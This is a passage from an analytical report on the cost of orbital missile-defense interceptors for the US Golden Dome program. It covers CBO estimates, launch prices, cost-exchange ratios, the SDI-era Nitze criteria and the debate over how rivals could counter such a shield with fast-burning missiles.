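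### Paying for the constellation four times

The orbital layer would cost $723 billion to acquire and $1 billion a year to operate, or $743 billion over 20 years, according to the passages of the estimate that TWZ quotes. The average satellite would cost $22 million.

Interceptors have to orbit at roughly 300 to 500 km to reach a rising missile in time, and air drag at that height brings them down within about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years therefore means building about 30,000, or nearly 1,600 a year once the first set is up. A ground-based interceptor can last 20 years or more, and crews can repair it.

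At $22 million each, 30,000 satellites would cost $660 billion. The other $63 billion of the acquisition cost is probably mostly development, though some of it may come from rounding, since four complete sets would be 31,200 satellites and cost $686 billion. Once the constellation is complete, replacements alone would cost about $34 billion a year, compared with an average of $18.5 billion a year for the whole Golden Dome program at its official price.

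If each satellite lasted ten years, the United States would need two sets in 20 years instead of four and would save about $340 billion, by this report's arithmetic. Refueling in orbit could extend their lives, but Stein and colleagues doubt that it suits a constellation like this. Every interceptor would need a fuel port, the refueling craft would have to dock thousands of times, and other parts would still wear out. Launching each satellite with more fuel might be simpler, but the rocket motor and electronics would have to work the first time after a decade in orbit.

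### What cheaper launch has already saved

Launch used to make up a much larger share of the cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) described a study in which defending against a single missile from Iran took 5,700 interceptors weighing 7,000 tonnes in total. Launching them would have cost $77 billion to $154 billion. At $500 per kilogram, the price CBO assumed in 2026, launching the same weight would cost $3.5 billion.

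Launch is only part of a constellation's cost, though people have sometimes mistaken it for the whole. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, once put the price of 1,000 one-tonne interceptors at $20 billion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No, Space-Based Missile Defense Will Not Cost Only $20 Billion* accepts his arithmetic but notes that the figure covers only launch, not the interceptors, their development or the ground stations.

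In May 2025 CBO calculated how much the fall in launch prices had saved by changing only the launch price in two older estimates, its own from 2004 and the National Research Council's from 2012. *Golden Dome's need for more SBIs may moot savings* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the price had fallen from about $10,000 per pound to about $1,200 per pound ($2,600 per kilogram). The first three rows below are CBO's figures as C4ISRNET reported them, and the last row is this report's subtraction.

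| 20-year cost, in 2025 dollars | 1,300 interceptors | 2,000 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $264 billion | $831 billion |
| Launch, in the original estimate | $116 billion | $335 billion |
| Estimate with 2025 launch prices | $161 billion | $542 billion |
| Launch, at 2025 prices | $13 billion | $46 billion |

The totals fell by 39 and 35 percent. But launch now makes up less than a tenth of each, so even free launch would save only another $13 billion or $46 billion.

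In the 2026 estimate, launch accounts for less than 5 percent of the orbital layer's cost, or at most $37 billion. Even if launch were free, the layer would still cost about $706 billion.

The 5 percent figure also implies a rough mass for CBO's satellites. At $500 per kilogram, $37 billion would pay to launch about 74,000 tonnes, or 2.5 tonnes for each of 30,000 satellites. This upper limit is almost exactly the 2,490 kg that Wright calculated for an interceptor that can cover 500 km in time.

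### Launch prices in late 2026

Nobody can buy a launch for $500 per kilogram yet. SpaceX's Falcon 9, the most common way to reach orbit, lists at $74 million in 2026, up from $70 million in 2025, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX's Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites*. Stein and colleagues calculate that this is about $4,200 per kilogram for a full load to low orbit. They say the Air Force has paid about 50 percent more than commercial customers, probably because of extra security.

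SpaceX's cost may be as low as $15 million a launch, or $857 per kilogram. But a government pays the higher price SpaceX charges, and a company with few competitors can keep most of the savings from a cheaper rocket.

The table below shows what CBO's constellation would cost at several launch prices. The figures are this report's calculations and assume 30,000 satellites of 2.5 tonnes each and $706 billion for everything except launch.

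| Launch price per kilogram | Launch bill over 20 years | Total for the orbital layer |
|---|---|---|
| $4,200 (Falcon 9 list price) | $315 billion | $1,020 billion |
| $2,600 (CBO's 2025 average) | $195 billion | $900 billion |
| $857 (SpaceX's reported cost) | $64 billion | $770 billion |
| $500 (CBO's 2026 assumption) | $37 billion | $743 billion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $714 billion |

Cutting the launch price from that of Falcon 9 to $500 would save nearly $280 billion. CBO has already counted that saving because it expects a new generation of heavy rockets, such as SpaceX's Starship, to deliver it. Cutting the price from $500 to $100 would save only another $30 billion.

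Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28, 2026, on its 14th test flight, and released its first operational Starlink satellites. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). Starship carried 26 more Starlinks on its next flight, in mid-November. A problem forced the booster to come down in the Gulf of Mexico instead of returning to its tower (EconoTimes, 2026, *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf*). But SpaceX caught the upper stage when it came back, the first time it had done so after an orbital flight (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*).

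Very low prices depend on reusing both stages many times with little repair, which SpaceX has yet to show, but $500 per kilogram looks much less speculative than it did a year ago. If a Starship can carry 100 tonnes, launching the first 7,800 satellites would take about 195 flights, and launching replacements would take about 39 a year. Falcon 9 would need about 1,100 launches for the first set.

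Launch capacity could still be tight. Stein and colleagues based their costs on Falcon 9 because they expect SpaceX to use Starship mostly for Starlink and data centers in orbit.

### How cheap could the satellites be?

Cheaper hardware could save far more than cheaper launch. Stein and colleagues assume $1.3 million per satellite, which is roughly the 1991 estimate for a Brilliant Pebble and its lifejacket, adjusted for inflation. At that price, 30,000 satellites cost $39 billion. Launching the satellites, which weigh 2.5 tonnes each, at $500 per kilogram adds $37 billion. The total is about $77 billion over 20 years, roughly a tenth of CBO's figure.

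Launch is then half the total cost. Its share depends on satellite and launch prices, which explains why the two studies seem to disagree: CBO found that launch hardly matters, while Stein and colleagues concluded that launch costs are still prohibitive for some constellations. Launch makes up 70 to 95 percent of Stein and colleagues' totals, which assume $1.3 million satellites and Falcon 9 prices, but it is a very small share of the total with $22 million satellites and Starship prices.

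Stein and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve $1.3 million. They chose it to favor the defender and call it the extreme low end. Management and other fees would raise it to $3.4 million in today's money. Applying a price meant for a 45 kg interceptor to a 2.5-tonne satellite favors the defender even more. Most of the satellite's mass is cheap propellant, but by Wright's rules it also includes the kill vehicle, about 700 kg of lifejacket, and 150 kg of booster tanks and structure.

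Supporters of cheap interceptors point to mass-produced satellites. An article in Aerospace America, the magazine of an engineers' association, cites about 7,000 Starlinks and 650 OneWeb satellites as proof that industry can mass-produce small spacecraft, and argues for building interceptors the same way. On numbers alone, this is convincing. SpaceX has more than 10,000 Starlinks in orbit, so industry already knows how to reach a rate of nearly 1,600 satellites a year.

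The part of an interceptor most like a Starlink satellite is the lifejacket, which houses it in orbit. Nobody mass-produces anything like the kill vehicle, which has to home in on an accelerating missile. Reliability is also a different problem, because an interceptor may sit almost idle for five years before its only real use. If a Starlink satellite fails, neighboring satellites carry its traffic, and SpaceX can learn from the failure the same day.

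Current U.S. kill vehicles are expensive. The one on the country's ground-based interceptors cost about $39 million in 2010, or $60 million in 2026 dollars. The Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched interceptor that also hits its targets in space, will cost nearly $30 million in 2027, up from about $27 million a few years earlier, though that price covers the whole missile and its kill vehicle costs less. Booz Allen's proposed satellites average just under $12 million, including their share of development.

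Mass production probably would not bring these prices down far enough. Aircraft manufacturers have a rule of thumb that unit cost falls 15 to 20 percent each time total output doubles. If industry has built about 50 of the ground-based kill vehicles at $60 million each and goes on to build 30,000, output will double a little over nine times. By this report's arithmetic, the last one would cost $8 million to $13 million. Reaching $1.3 million would require a cut of about 34 percent with every doubling.

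This test is crude because a new design for mass production could start from a much lower price, and a kill vehicle built for a silo differs from one built for orbit. The estimate also covers only the kill vehicle, not a booster or lifejacket. Still, it suggests that $1.3 million for the complete satellite is unachievable for now, and that CBO's $22 million, though perhaps too high for the thousandth satellite, isn't absurd.

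Cheaper interceptors would also make the shield easier to test. Showing a failure rate below one in 430 would take about 1,300 successful tests in a row. The interceptors for those tests would cost $29 billion at $22 million each, but only $1.7 billion at $1.3 million each.

### What else cheap launch can buy

The small savings in CBO's table understate the value of cheap launch because CBO kept the satellite design fixed. When weight costs less to launch, engineers can choose a different design.

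One option is to build a heavier kill vehicle from cheaper parts. In Wright's formulas, each extra kilogram of kill vehicle, before fueling, adds about 83 kg to the satellite because the booster and lifejacket must grow to match. Launching that extra 83 kg costs about $350,000 at Falcon 9's list price and $42,000 at $500 per kilogram. At the lower price, doubling the kill vehicle from 30 to 60 kg would add $1.25 million to each satellite's launch cost. The heavier design would be worth it if commercial-grade parts saved more than that plus the cost of a bigger booster.

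The other option is a faster interceptor, which reaches farther, so fewer are needed. Stein and colleagues calculated the cost of defending against the 110 silos at Hami with interceptors of three different speeds, assuming the hardware costs $1.3 million at any speed. The last column shows the same calculation with a launch price of $500 per kilogram.

| Burnout velocity | Interceptors in orbit | Satellite mass | First set at $4,200/kg | First set at $500/kg |
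|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/s | 27,319 | 715 kg | $118 billion | $45 billion |
| 6 km/s | 12,452 | 1,835 kg | $112 billion | $28 billion |
| 8 km/s | 7,094 | 5,420 kg | $171 billion | $28 billion |

At today's launch prices, there is little reason to make interceptors faster than 4 km/s. With cheap launch, raising the speed to 6 km/s saves almost 40 percent, and it would save more than half if each satellite cost $22 million to build. The real gain would be smaller because faster interceptors cost more and lose more of their reach to acceleration. The American Physical Society's 2003 study also described speeds much above 5 km/s as highly aspirational. Still, this is probably the best argument that Starship changes the economics of orbital defense, since a defender could extend each interceptor's reach by adding propellant instead of buying more kill vehicles.

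### Why the estimates differ

Cost estimates for orbital interceptors run from $25 billion to more than $6 trillion. Much of that range comes from different assumptions about how many missiles the shield must stop. Dividing each total by the number of interceptors in orbit removes that difference and gives the cost of keeping one there for 20 years, including replacements.

*Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* (Harrison, 2025) estimates that six possible shields would cost from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion over 20 years. Todd Harrison built these estimates from dozens of components, using a ratio of about 1,000 orbiting interceptors per missile in a salvo. A shield against long-range missiles that relied mainly on orbital weapons would cost $2.4 trillion, 92 percent of it for the interceptors. A ground-based shield would give the United States similar protection for $406 billion but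 would not cover the rest of the world. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an estimate from Harrison's institute that countering a salvo of 250 missiles would require 249,500 boost-phase interceptors.

| Estimate | Interceptors kept in orbit | Cost over 20 years | Cost per interceptor kept in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, 2025, high | 2,000 | $542 billion | $271 million |
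| CBO, 2025, low | 1,300 | $161 billion | $124 million |
| CBO, 2026 | 7,800 | $743 billion | $95 million |
| Harrison's institute, 250 missiles | 249,500 | over $6 trillion | $24 million |
| Stein and colleagues, Hami silos, 4 km/s | 27,319 | $470 billion | $17 million |
| $1.3 million satellites, $500/kg launch | 7,800 | $77 billion | $10 million |

The last column, the last row and the 20-year total for Stein and colleagues are this report's calculations. That total is four times the cost of their first set. If Harrison's satellites also last five years, each costs about $6 million, little more than a quarter of CBO's price, presumably partly because a program building a million satellites would get much better at it. Stein and colleagues write that a doubled constellation against Russia's Sarmat missiles would cost about $4 billion, but their table implies about $23 billion.

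Wright didn't estimate a total cost, but his satellite masses change other people's estimates. Booz Allen expected to launch 100 satellites for about $70 million, or all 2,000 for $1.4 billion. If each satellite weighed 2,490 kg instead of 80 kg, launching all 2,000 at Falcon 9's list price would cost about $21 billion, most of the $25 billion that Booz Allen proposed for the entire system.

### The Pentagon's objection

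General Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects the outside estimates. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reported that he told lawmakers the groups producing them "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out". The Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary* also quotes him as saying "they're not estimating what I'm building."

The second complaint is fair, because CBO itself wrote that it could not estimate the cost of the actual program without the Pentagon's design. Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at CSIS, credited CBO in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) for admitting this.

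The complaint about legacy systems is weaker, because CBO clearly assumed a good deal of progress. Its $22 million for a complete satellite is little more than a third of what the existing ground-based kill vehicle alone costs, and the launch price it assumed is about an eighth of Falcon 9's. CBO also allowed less money for each interceptor kept in orbit than in either of its 2025 figures, though that comparison is loose because the constellations had different designs.

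The CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate for Golden Dome may be too high. Guetlein says the interceptor price it uses exceeds the program's affordability targets and that he is pressing industry for cheaper designs, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon rejects CBO's $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate*. The Pentagon has not published those targets, so outsiders cannot check his claim. By contrast, *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock* (Erwin 2025) describes how Harrison put his cost model online and invited critics to try their own numbers.

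The official price of $185 billion gives a rough idea of how much each satellite could cost. If 60 percent went to orbital interceptors, the same share as in CBO's estimate, $111 billion would be available over about ten years. That would pay for one set of 7,800 satellites, enough to defend against ten missiles, at $14 million each, or for that set and its replacements at $7 million each. Both figures include launch and development. Industry might manage the higher one.

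### The price of a shield against China

A shield that could end deterrence would need far more interceptors, roughly 165,000 to 400,000 to counter a simultaneous launch from China's silos at Hami and Yumen. The table gives the yearly cost of replacing a fifth of them at three prices per satellite delivered to orbit: $1.7 million for the cheapest hardware with $500 launch, the $6 million implied by Harrison's institute, and CBO's $22 million.

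| Cost per satellite | 165,000 in orbit | 400,000 in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| $1.7 million | $56 billion a year | $136 billion a year |
| $6 million | $200 billion a year | $480 billion a year |
| $22 million | $730 billion a year | $1,760 billion a year |

The whole American defense budget was about $880 billion when Harrison wrote. At CBO's price, even the smaller constellation would use more than four fifths of it. At $6 million, the same constellation would take nearly a quarter, about the most that Harrison allowed in any year for his largest shield. Interceptors flying at 6 km/s might cut the number needed by 40 to 50 percent, but China's mobile missiles and submarines would raise it again.

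## Is another missile cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop it?

A rival can answer a shield by building more missiles, and the shield's owner then has to add satellites. The side that spends less on each addition can keep going longer. Strategists compare the two sides' spending with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost of stopping one more missile divided by the attacker's cost of adding it. A ratio above 1 favors the attacker.

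This argument predates orbital interceptors. In the 1960s Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, spent most of a year studying how to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, he concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any damage-limiting measures with a larger attack, for less money than the measures cost. His finding helped shift American policy from limiting damage to protecting the country's second-strike capability.

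### The test Nitze set

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, applied this reasoning to the Strategic Defense Initiative in a February 1985 speech in Philadelphia. He said a defense had to work, survive attack, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning cheaper to expand than the Soviet offense was. These requirements became known as the Nitze criteria, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

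Reagan made the last two conditions official that May. *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a White House directive on how officials should describe the program, explains that an enemy has an incentive to strike a defense first in a crisis if the defense is easy to destroy, and to build more missiles if it is expensive to extend.

The second condition decides an arms race because it determines which side can offset the other's weapons for less money. At a ratio of 10, a rival can cancel $10 billion of new interceptors with $1 billion of new missiles, leaving the defender poorer and no safer. At a ratio of one tenth, the rival would have to spend $10 billion to cancel $1 billion of interceptors, and might prefer to negotiate. Moscow was already threatening to answer defenses with more missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that a week after Nitze's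 speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam noted the Soviet argument that SDI would force them to build up their ICBMs.

Many SDI supporters hated the test. Daniel Graham, the retired general behind High Frontier, said Nitze had written it to kill the program. General William Burns, who had worked for Nitze, replied that it was meant to kill only "an early, imprudent deployment". Ikle, in his *Memorandum From the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy*, complained that the criteria required a guarantee against attacks "we have only imagined".

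Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected that the first deployment of any system carries large fixed costs, which a comparison of one interceptor with one warhead does not capture. *SDI Briefing*, a January 1987 White House staff memo by Tobey and Steiner, called his point "limited but legitimate". Tobey and Steiner still wanted to keep the criterion, because dropping it would invite the charge that SDI encouraged the Soviets to build more missiles. Their compromise was to remove specific cost comparisons from the policy guidance.

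Weinberger's objection has an easy answer, which is to leave the fixed costs out. The calculations below do so, and this helps the defender.

### The 1990 dispute in *Nature*

In April 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued in *Nature* that Brilliant Pebbles passed Nitze's test. They proposed a trial constellation of 100 Pebbles for $1 billion. Their main target was the ten-warhead SS-18 (Voevoda), and they used their long estimate of 600 seconds for its burn and warhead release.

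Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long criticized SDI, replied in the same journal that summer that the Soviet Union already had faster-burning missiles, including the single-warhead Topol, which he thought burned for 180 seconds. He added that it could build a solid-fuel missile that burned for only 100 seconds and weighed just 5 percent more than a slower-burning one. Stein and colleagues, who describe the exchange, cite data from a Topol-based space launcher that put the burn time at 186 seconds. They estimate that the SS-18 burns for as little as 245 seconds.

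In the following table, this report uses Stein and colleagues' formula to try to settle the argument. It assumes that Pebbles fly at 6 km/s, leave 30 seconds after the missile's launch and never miss. Each Pebble costs $1.4 million excluding launch, the top of the designer's range in 1990. Every missile starts from a field the size of Dombarovsky, and the constellation covers latitudes up to 55.4 degrees.

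| Missile, and seconds from its launch to the last useful hit | Pebbles per extra missile | Cost per extra missile | Cost per extra warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18, 600 s (Canavan and Teller) | 11 | $16 million | $1.6 million |
| SS-18, 345 s (burn plus 100 s) | 36 | $50 million | $5 million |
| SS-18, 245 s (burn only) | 74 | $104 million | $10 million |
| Topol, 186 s | 137 | $192 million | $192 million |
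| Garwin's fast missile, 100 s | 601 | $840 million | $840 million |

The ratio also depends on the attacker's cost. In the 1980s Garwin estimated that Midgetman, a small American single-warhead ICBM, would cost about $10 million per warhead in a silo. That included ten years of operation, roughly how long SDI expected a Pebble to last. Soviet costs may have been quite different, and a warhead on an SS-18 was probably cheaper than one on a small missile because ten warheads shared a rocket and a silo.

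With Canavan and Teller's timing, the defense has a cost advantage of about six to one. If the Pebbles must arrive before the SS-18's engines stop, the costs are roughly equal, and if they also fly at 4 km/s instead of 6, the offense has an advantage of more than two to one. Allowing another 100 seconds gives the defense a two-to-one advantage again, but the missile has probably released most of its warheads by then. The Defense Science Board later adopted 100 seconds after burnout as the latest useful time for a hit, and noted that in many cases even that would be too late.

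Canavan and Teller had a respectable case against the SS-18s that the Soviet Union had already built. But the test is about the cost of stopping the next missile, and Moscow could choose a different kind. The interceptors needed to stop a silo-based missile with the Topol's burn time would cost 19 times as much as the missile, and those needed to stop Garwin's fast missile would cost more than 80 times as much. The real Topol was launched from trucks, which cost more than silos. At Garwin's price of $70 million for a mobile missile, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1, so the defense still fails the test.

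Garwin was nearer the truth, and Canavan had already conceded part of the point. Canavan estimated in *SDI* in March 1990 that about 20 percent of the interceptors would be within range if the Soviet Union launched all its missiles at once. He expected that faster missiles in more compact launch areas could reduce the defenders' effectiveness tenfold. He answered that the interceptors' price should also fall tenfold, which he said was the purpose of the Pebbles program, but the available price estimates rose.

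Other work from Los Alamos, where Canavan was based, also suggested that the margin was thin. *Near-term boost-phase defense sensitivities* concludes that single-warhead mobile missiles should get through near-term defenses, and that worse interceptor performance would eliminate the defense's economic margin. Each warhead also costs more to stop as the shield approaches perfection. *Average deployments versus missile and defender parameters* estimates that orbital interceptors could efficiently remove about half the warheads in an attack by heavy missiles. They would be half as effective against the next 30 percent, and removing another 10 percent could require doubling the constellation. Even then, 10 percent of the warheads would get through, while ending deterrence requires reducing that share to something like 0.2 percent.

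### What another missile costs

The cost of one more ICBM should include the warhead, silo and upkeep as well as the rocket. *Post-Cold War Conflict Deterrence* (1997), a National Academies report, estimates that a nuclear weapon and its delivery system cost $10 million to $100 million, or very roughly $20 million to $200 million in today's money. Garwin's estimates for the Midgetman missile come to about $30 million in a silo and $210 million on a truck.

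These are old American figures, and the highest is about ten times the lowest. The calculations here use $100 million as the cost of a new silo-based missile with one warhead and 20 years of upkeep. China could well spend less, because it builds in large numbers and pays lower wages. It has also already paid for many of its silos. Around 200 in its new fields may still be empty and need only a missile and a warhead.

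### The ratio at today's prices

CBO's design needs 7,800 interceptors to take two shots at each of ten missiles, so an eleventh missile in the salvo would require another 780. If one missile costs $100 million, the defender breaks even only if each satellite costs about $128,000, including its launch. Even if the hardware were free, launching a satellite of 2.5 tonnes, the mass that CBO's launch costs imply, could cost no more than $51 per kilogram.

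Replacements would bring the 780 satellites to about 3,000 over 20 years, which lowers the break-even price to $33,000 per satellite. Even if the satellites themselves were free, launching them could cost no more than $13 per kilogram. CBO assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, nearly 40 times as high.

The next table compares several satellite prices with that threshold. The calculations are this report's own and omit development costs, which the defender pays only once.

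| Cost of each satellite in orbit | Defender's cost over 20 years, per extra missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million (CBO) | $66 billion | 660 |
| $6 million (implied by Harrison's institute) | $18 billion | 180 |
| $2.55 million ($1.3 million hardware, $500/kg launch) | $7.7 billion | 77 |
| $1.25 million (free hardware, $500/kg launch) | $3.8 billion | 38 |
| $250,000 (free hardware, $100/kg launch) | $750 million | 7.5 |
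| $33,000 | $100 million | 1 |

At any plausible missile price, the defense costs more than the missile. CBO's ratio of defense cost to missile cost is 330 if the missile costs $200 million and 2,200 if it costs $30 million.

A better interceptor narrows the cost gap somewhat. Stein and colleagues' constellation against the Hami silos has about 113 interceptors per missile if they fly at 6 km/s, or 226 with two shots at each missile. If hardware costs $1.3 million per interceptor and launch costs $500 per kilogram, the interceptors cost about 19 times as much as the missile. This is probably the best case for the defense that published figures support, and it still assumes an improbably low hardware price and instant acceleration.

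Ending deterrence would take about four shots per missile instead of two, which doubles every ratio in the table. Canavan thought even a third shot was hard to justify when each interceptor hit 90 percent of the time and cost $1 million, unless the boost phase was too short for the defense to fire, check the result and fire again, as it is with solid-fuel missiles.

The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, written during the SDI debate, argued that the cost-exchange ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose the program because the unfavorable estimates relied on old technology. Much of the progress supporters hoped for has since happened, especially in launch, but the ratio is still unfavorable because the defender needs several hundred satellites per missile, even if each satellite costs less. CBO wrote that orbital interceptors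 have "a high cost per kill", as Defense One (2026) reported, and that the shield it analyzed would cost $448 billion without them.

### What works in the defender's favor

The simple ratio is based on a single missile field, but the same constellation also covers distant fields in its band of latitudes. A defender with enough satellites to intercept missiles from the 120 silos at Yumen can also intercept 120 similar missiles from North Korea at no extra cost. Extending the same density of coverage north from Hami's latitude to Russia's heavy missiles would take about 22 percent more satellites. Russia could then add dozens of missiles at Dombarovsky, which has 34 silos, before the United States had to launch more satellites.

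If three rivals with widely separated missile fields each added one missile to a field already at the constellation's limit, a single set of 780 satellites would counter all three missiles. The ratio would fall from 660 to 220. But a rival acting alone can avoid this by putting its new missiles in the field that is already hardest to cover.

Dispersal of the rival's missiles can help the defender much more. Canavan's method for widely spread launches gives a rough estimate for CBO's design, assuming its interceptors can travel about 650 km in time. If a rival spread its missiles evenly over 8,000 by 1,500 km, roughly the old Soviet launch area, the defender would need about 39 satellites per missile instead of 780.

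| Cost-exchange ratio | $22 million satellites | $2.55 million satellites |
|---|---|---|
| New missiles all in the largest field | 660 | 77 |
| One new missile in each of three distant fields | 220 | 26 |
| Missiles spread evenly over the Soviet launch area | 33 | 4 |

If satellites are very cheap and the enemy's missiles are widely dispersed, the ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost gets close enough to 1 that the defender might have the advantage. At $250,000 per satellite, the ratio would be about 0.4, so stopping another missile would cost less than adding one.

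The attacker, though, chooses where to put its missiles and has a strong incentive to bunch them together. China has already done so. Its fields at Hami and Yumen are so close together that counting both reduces the number of interceptors needed per silo by only 28 percent compared with Hami alone. Mobile missiles can spread out to survive an attack and gather again before they launch. *SBI Allocation Between Heavy and Singlet Missiles* (West and Canavan, 1991) takes this tactic into account. But concentrated missiles are easier targets for a counterforce strike, so a rival that fears both a first strike and a shield has to compromise between dispersing its missiles and concentrating them, which helps the defense somewhat.

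### Paying anyway

A rich country may choose to outspend its rival. If the defender is ten times as rich, spending $10 on interceptors for every $1 the rival spends on missiles puts an equal burden on both. A larger gap in wealth could offset a higher ratio, but at CBO's prices the defender would have to be 660 times as rich as its rival to counter each added missile at an equal burden.

Suppose the United States spent an extra $100 billion a year, more than a tenth of its recent defense budget, on interceptors for 20 years. At $22 million per satellite, this would offset about 30 new missiles, which would cost the rival $3 billion, or $150 million a year. At $2.55 million per satellite, it would offset about 260 missiles, which would cost the rival $26 billion, or $1.3 billion a year. That would strain North Korea but not China.

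Some supporters of missile defense reject the comparison. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, objects to rejecting an effective, survivable defense on marginal cost alone. He points out that the test assumes the adversary knows the true ratio and is confident in it. In practice, each government would be guessing at the other's costs. That uncertainty matters when the ratio is near 1, because a rival might overestimate the defense and give up building more missiles. But a rival facing a ratio of 77 could be wrong by a factor of ten and still find it worthwhile to build them.

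A better reason to ignore the ratio is that a missile can destroy far more than it costs. The National Academies report estimates that a half-megaton weapon could kill half a million people, and values the loss at around $500 billion, or about $1 trillion today. At that value, spending $66 billion to stop one warhead is worthwhile if the warhead would otherwise have more than about a 7 percent chance of hitting a city over 20 years. This reasoning can justify defending against an accidental launch, where nobody is trying to build more missiles than the shield can stop, or against a country that cannot afford more missiles.

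Spending $66 billion on a shield against a major power would buy protection only until the rival spent another $100 million. According to TWZ, CBO expects that even the limited system it studied could prompt smaller adversaries to enlarge their missile forces, and that Russia and China might do the same although they could already overwhelm it. If money were the only constraint, China could probably stay ahead of the interceptors indefinitely. Its supply of warheads and the speed of its factories may limit it before money does, but the defender has production limits too. At CBO's ratio, and ignoring the distance between the silo fields, 200 more missiles in China's empty silos would require about 156,000 more interceptors in orbit.

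## How could a rival get its warheads past the interceptors?

A rival can keep its second strike without buying hundreds of extra missiles. It can rebuild its missiles so that interceptors have less time to reach them, trick the defense into wasting shots, or switch to weapons that never rise into space. Soviet and American scientists worked out most of these methods in the 1980s.

### The asymmetric response

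In 1986 three Soviet scientists, Yevgeni Velikhov, Roald Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, set out a reply to the Strategic Defense Initiative in their book *Weaponry in Space*. Soviet officials called it the "asymmetric response" because it aimed to defeat an American shield without building a matching one. According to Stein and colleagues, the plan was both to attack the shield, including its satellites, and to change the missile force. The Soviet Union could build more missiles, put more warheads on each, add cheap unarmed missiles, coordinate its launches, fly flatter trajectories, shorten burn times and dim the exhaust.

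The Soviet government first focused on missile defenses of its own, some of them in space, and approved a large research program on them in July 1985. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs its decisions from the papers of a Communist Party official who advised on the defense industry. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* quotes Mikhail Gorbachev asking his advisers in March 1986, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" The emphasis moved to countermeasures after the Reykjavik summit that October. By July 1987 the military and the defense industry had a detailed plan for countermeasures, most of which used proven technology and was fairly cheap.

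The Soviet Union never carried out the missile part of this plan. It was a contingency plan in case arms talks failed or the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The country was also halfway through replacing its missiles, so the changes would have had to wait for the next generation in the mid-1990s. Podvig's evidence shows that Soviet engineers expected to beat the shield and that their confidence helped Soviet leaders accept cuts in their missile force, but it does not show that the countermeasures would have worked.

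The evidence that China adopted the same approach is weaker. Stein and colleagues cite a 2004 dissertation by Jeffrey Lewis, one of those colleagues. The dissertation reports that senior Chinese diplomats and military specialists said they would copy the Soviet response, which they called the "Andropov solution". Those remarks are secondhand and more than 20 years old. China's new silo fields and its work on glide vehicles are consistent with this approach, but China could have had other reasons for both.

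### Missiles that burn out sooner

A solid-fuel rocket burns faster if its designers expose more of the propellant to the flame at once. The missile then accelerates harder while it is still low, where the air is thick, so it needs a stronger body and loses more energy to drag. As a result, the missile must be heavier or carry a smaller payload.

The published estimates of that penalty come from the SDI debate. The figures for the MX, a large American missile that carried ten warheads, and the much smaller Midgetman come from *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) and *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (Bethe, Garwin and colleagues, 1984). *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* also reports the estimate prepared for the Fletcher panel, which reviewed missile defense technology for the Pentagon.

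| Missile | Burn time | Altitude at burnout | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MX, standard | 180 s | 200 km | none |
| Garwin's fast missile | 100 s | not given | 5% more weight |
| Fletcher panel estimate | under 60 s, with warheads released by 60 s | not given | up to 20% of payload |
| MX-sized, fast-burning | under 60 s | 80–90 km | 25% of payload |
| Midgetman, standard | 220 s | 340 km | none |
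| Midgetman, fast-burning | 50 s | 80 km | 22 tonnes instead of 19, including decoys |

These designs exist only on paper, but their results agree fairly well. Shortening a missile's burn to 100 seconds would reduce its payload only slightly, and shortening it to 60 seconds would reduce the payload by perhaps a fifth or a quarter. A country that mainly wants to threaten cities could accept either reduction.

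A missile that burned out in either 60 or 100 seconds would be extremely hard to intercept from orbit. In this report's calculations, the American Physical Society's standard interceptor leaves 45 seconds after the missile's launch. It would travel 11 km before the 60-second missile burned out and about 140 km before the 100-second missile did. The 100-second missile would probably burn out at an altitude of around 130 km, so an interceptor orbiting at 300 km would have to descend 170 km to meet it and would arrive too late even if it started directly overhead.

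Simple formulas for the size of a constellation leave out this descent. A higher burnout velocity would barely help, because the interceptor would still be accelerating when time ran out. Lower orbits would shorten the trip, but air drag would bring the satellites down much sooner. A faster missile clears the clouds earlier, which might give the defense a few more seconds. Even with ten more seconds, only satellites almost directly overhead could reach the 100-second missile.

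The atmosphere also protects the fastest-burning missiles. Bethe and colleagues point out that friction would blind the heat-seeking sensor of an interceptor that followed a missile into the atmosphere. A missile that burned out at 80 or 90 km would have this protection for its whole boost phase. Carter called fast-burning missiles "a potent, even decisive, countermeasure against almost all concepts for boost-phase intercept."

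No country has publicly fielded an ICBM that burns for only 100 seconds. The nearest evidence is Russia's Topol-M, which entered service in 1997. Stein and colleagues cite reporting that its designers gave it a much shorter burn than the older Topol's 186 seconds to complicate missile defense. But most of the solid-fuel missiles that an orbital shield would face today burn for about three minutes, presumably because no country has yet had to evade interceptors in orbit.

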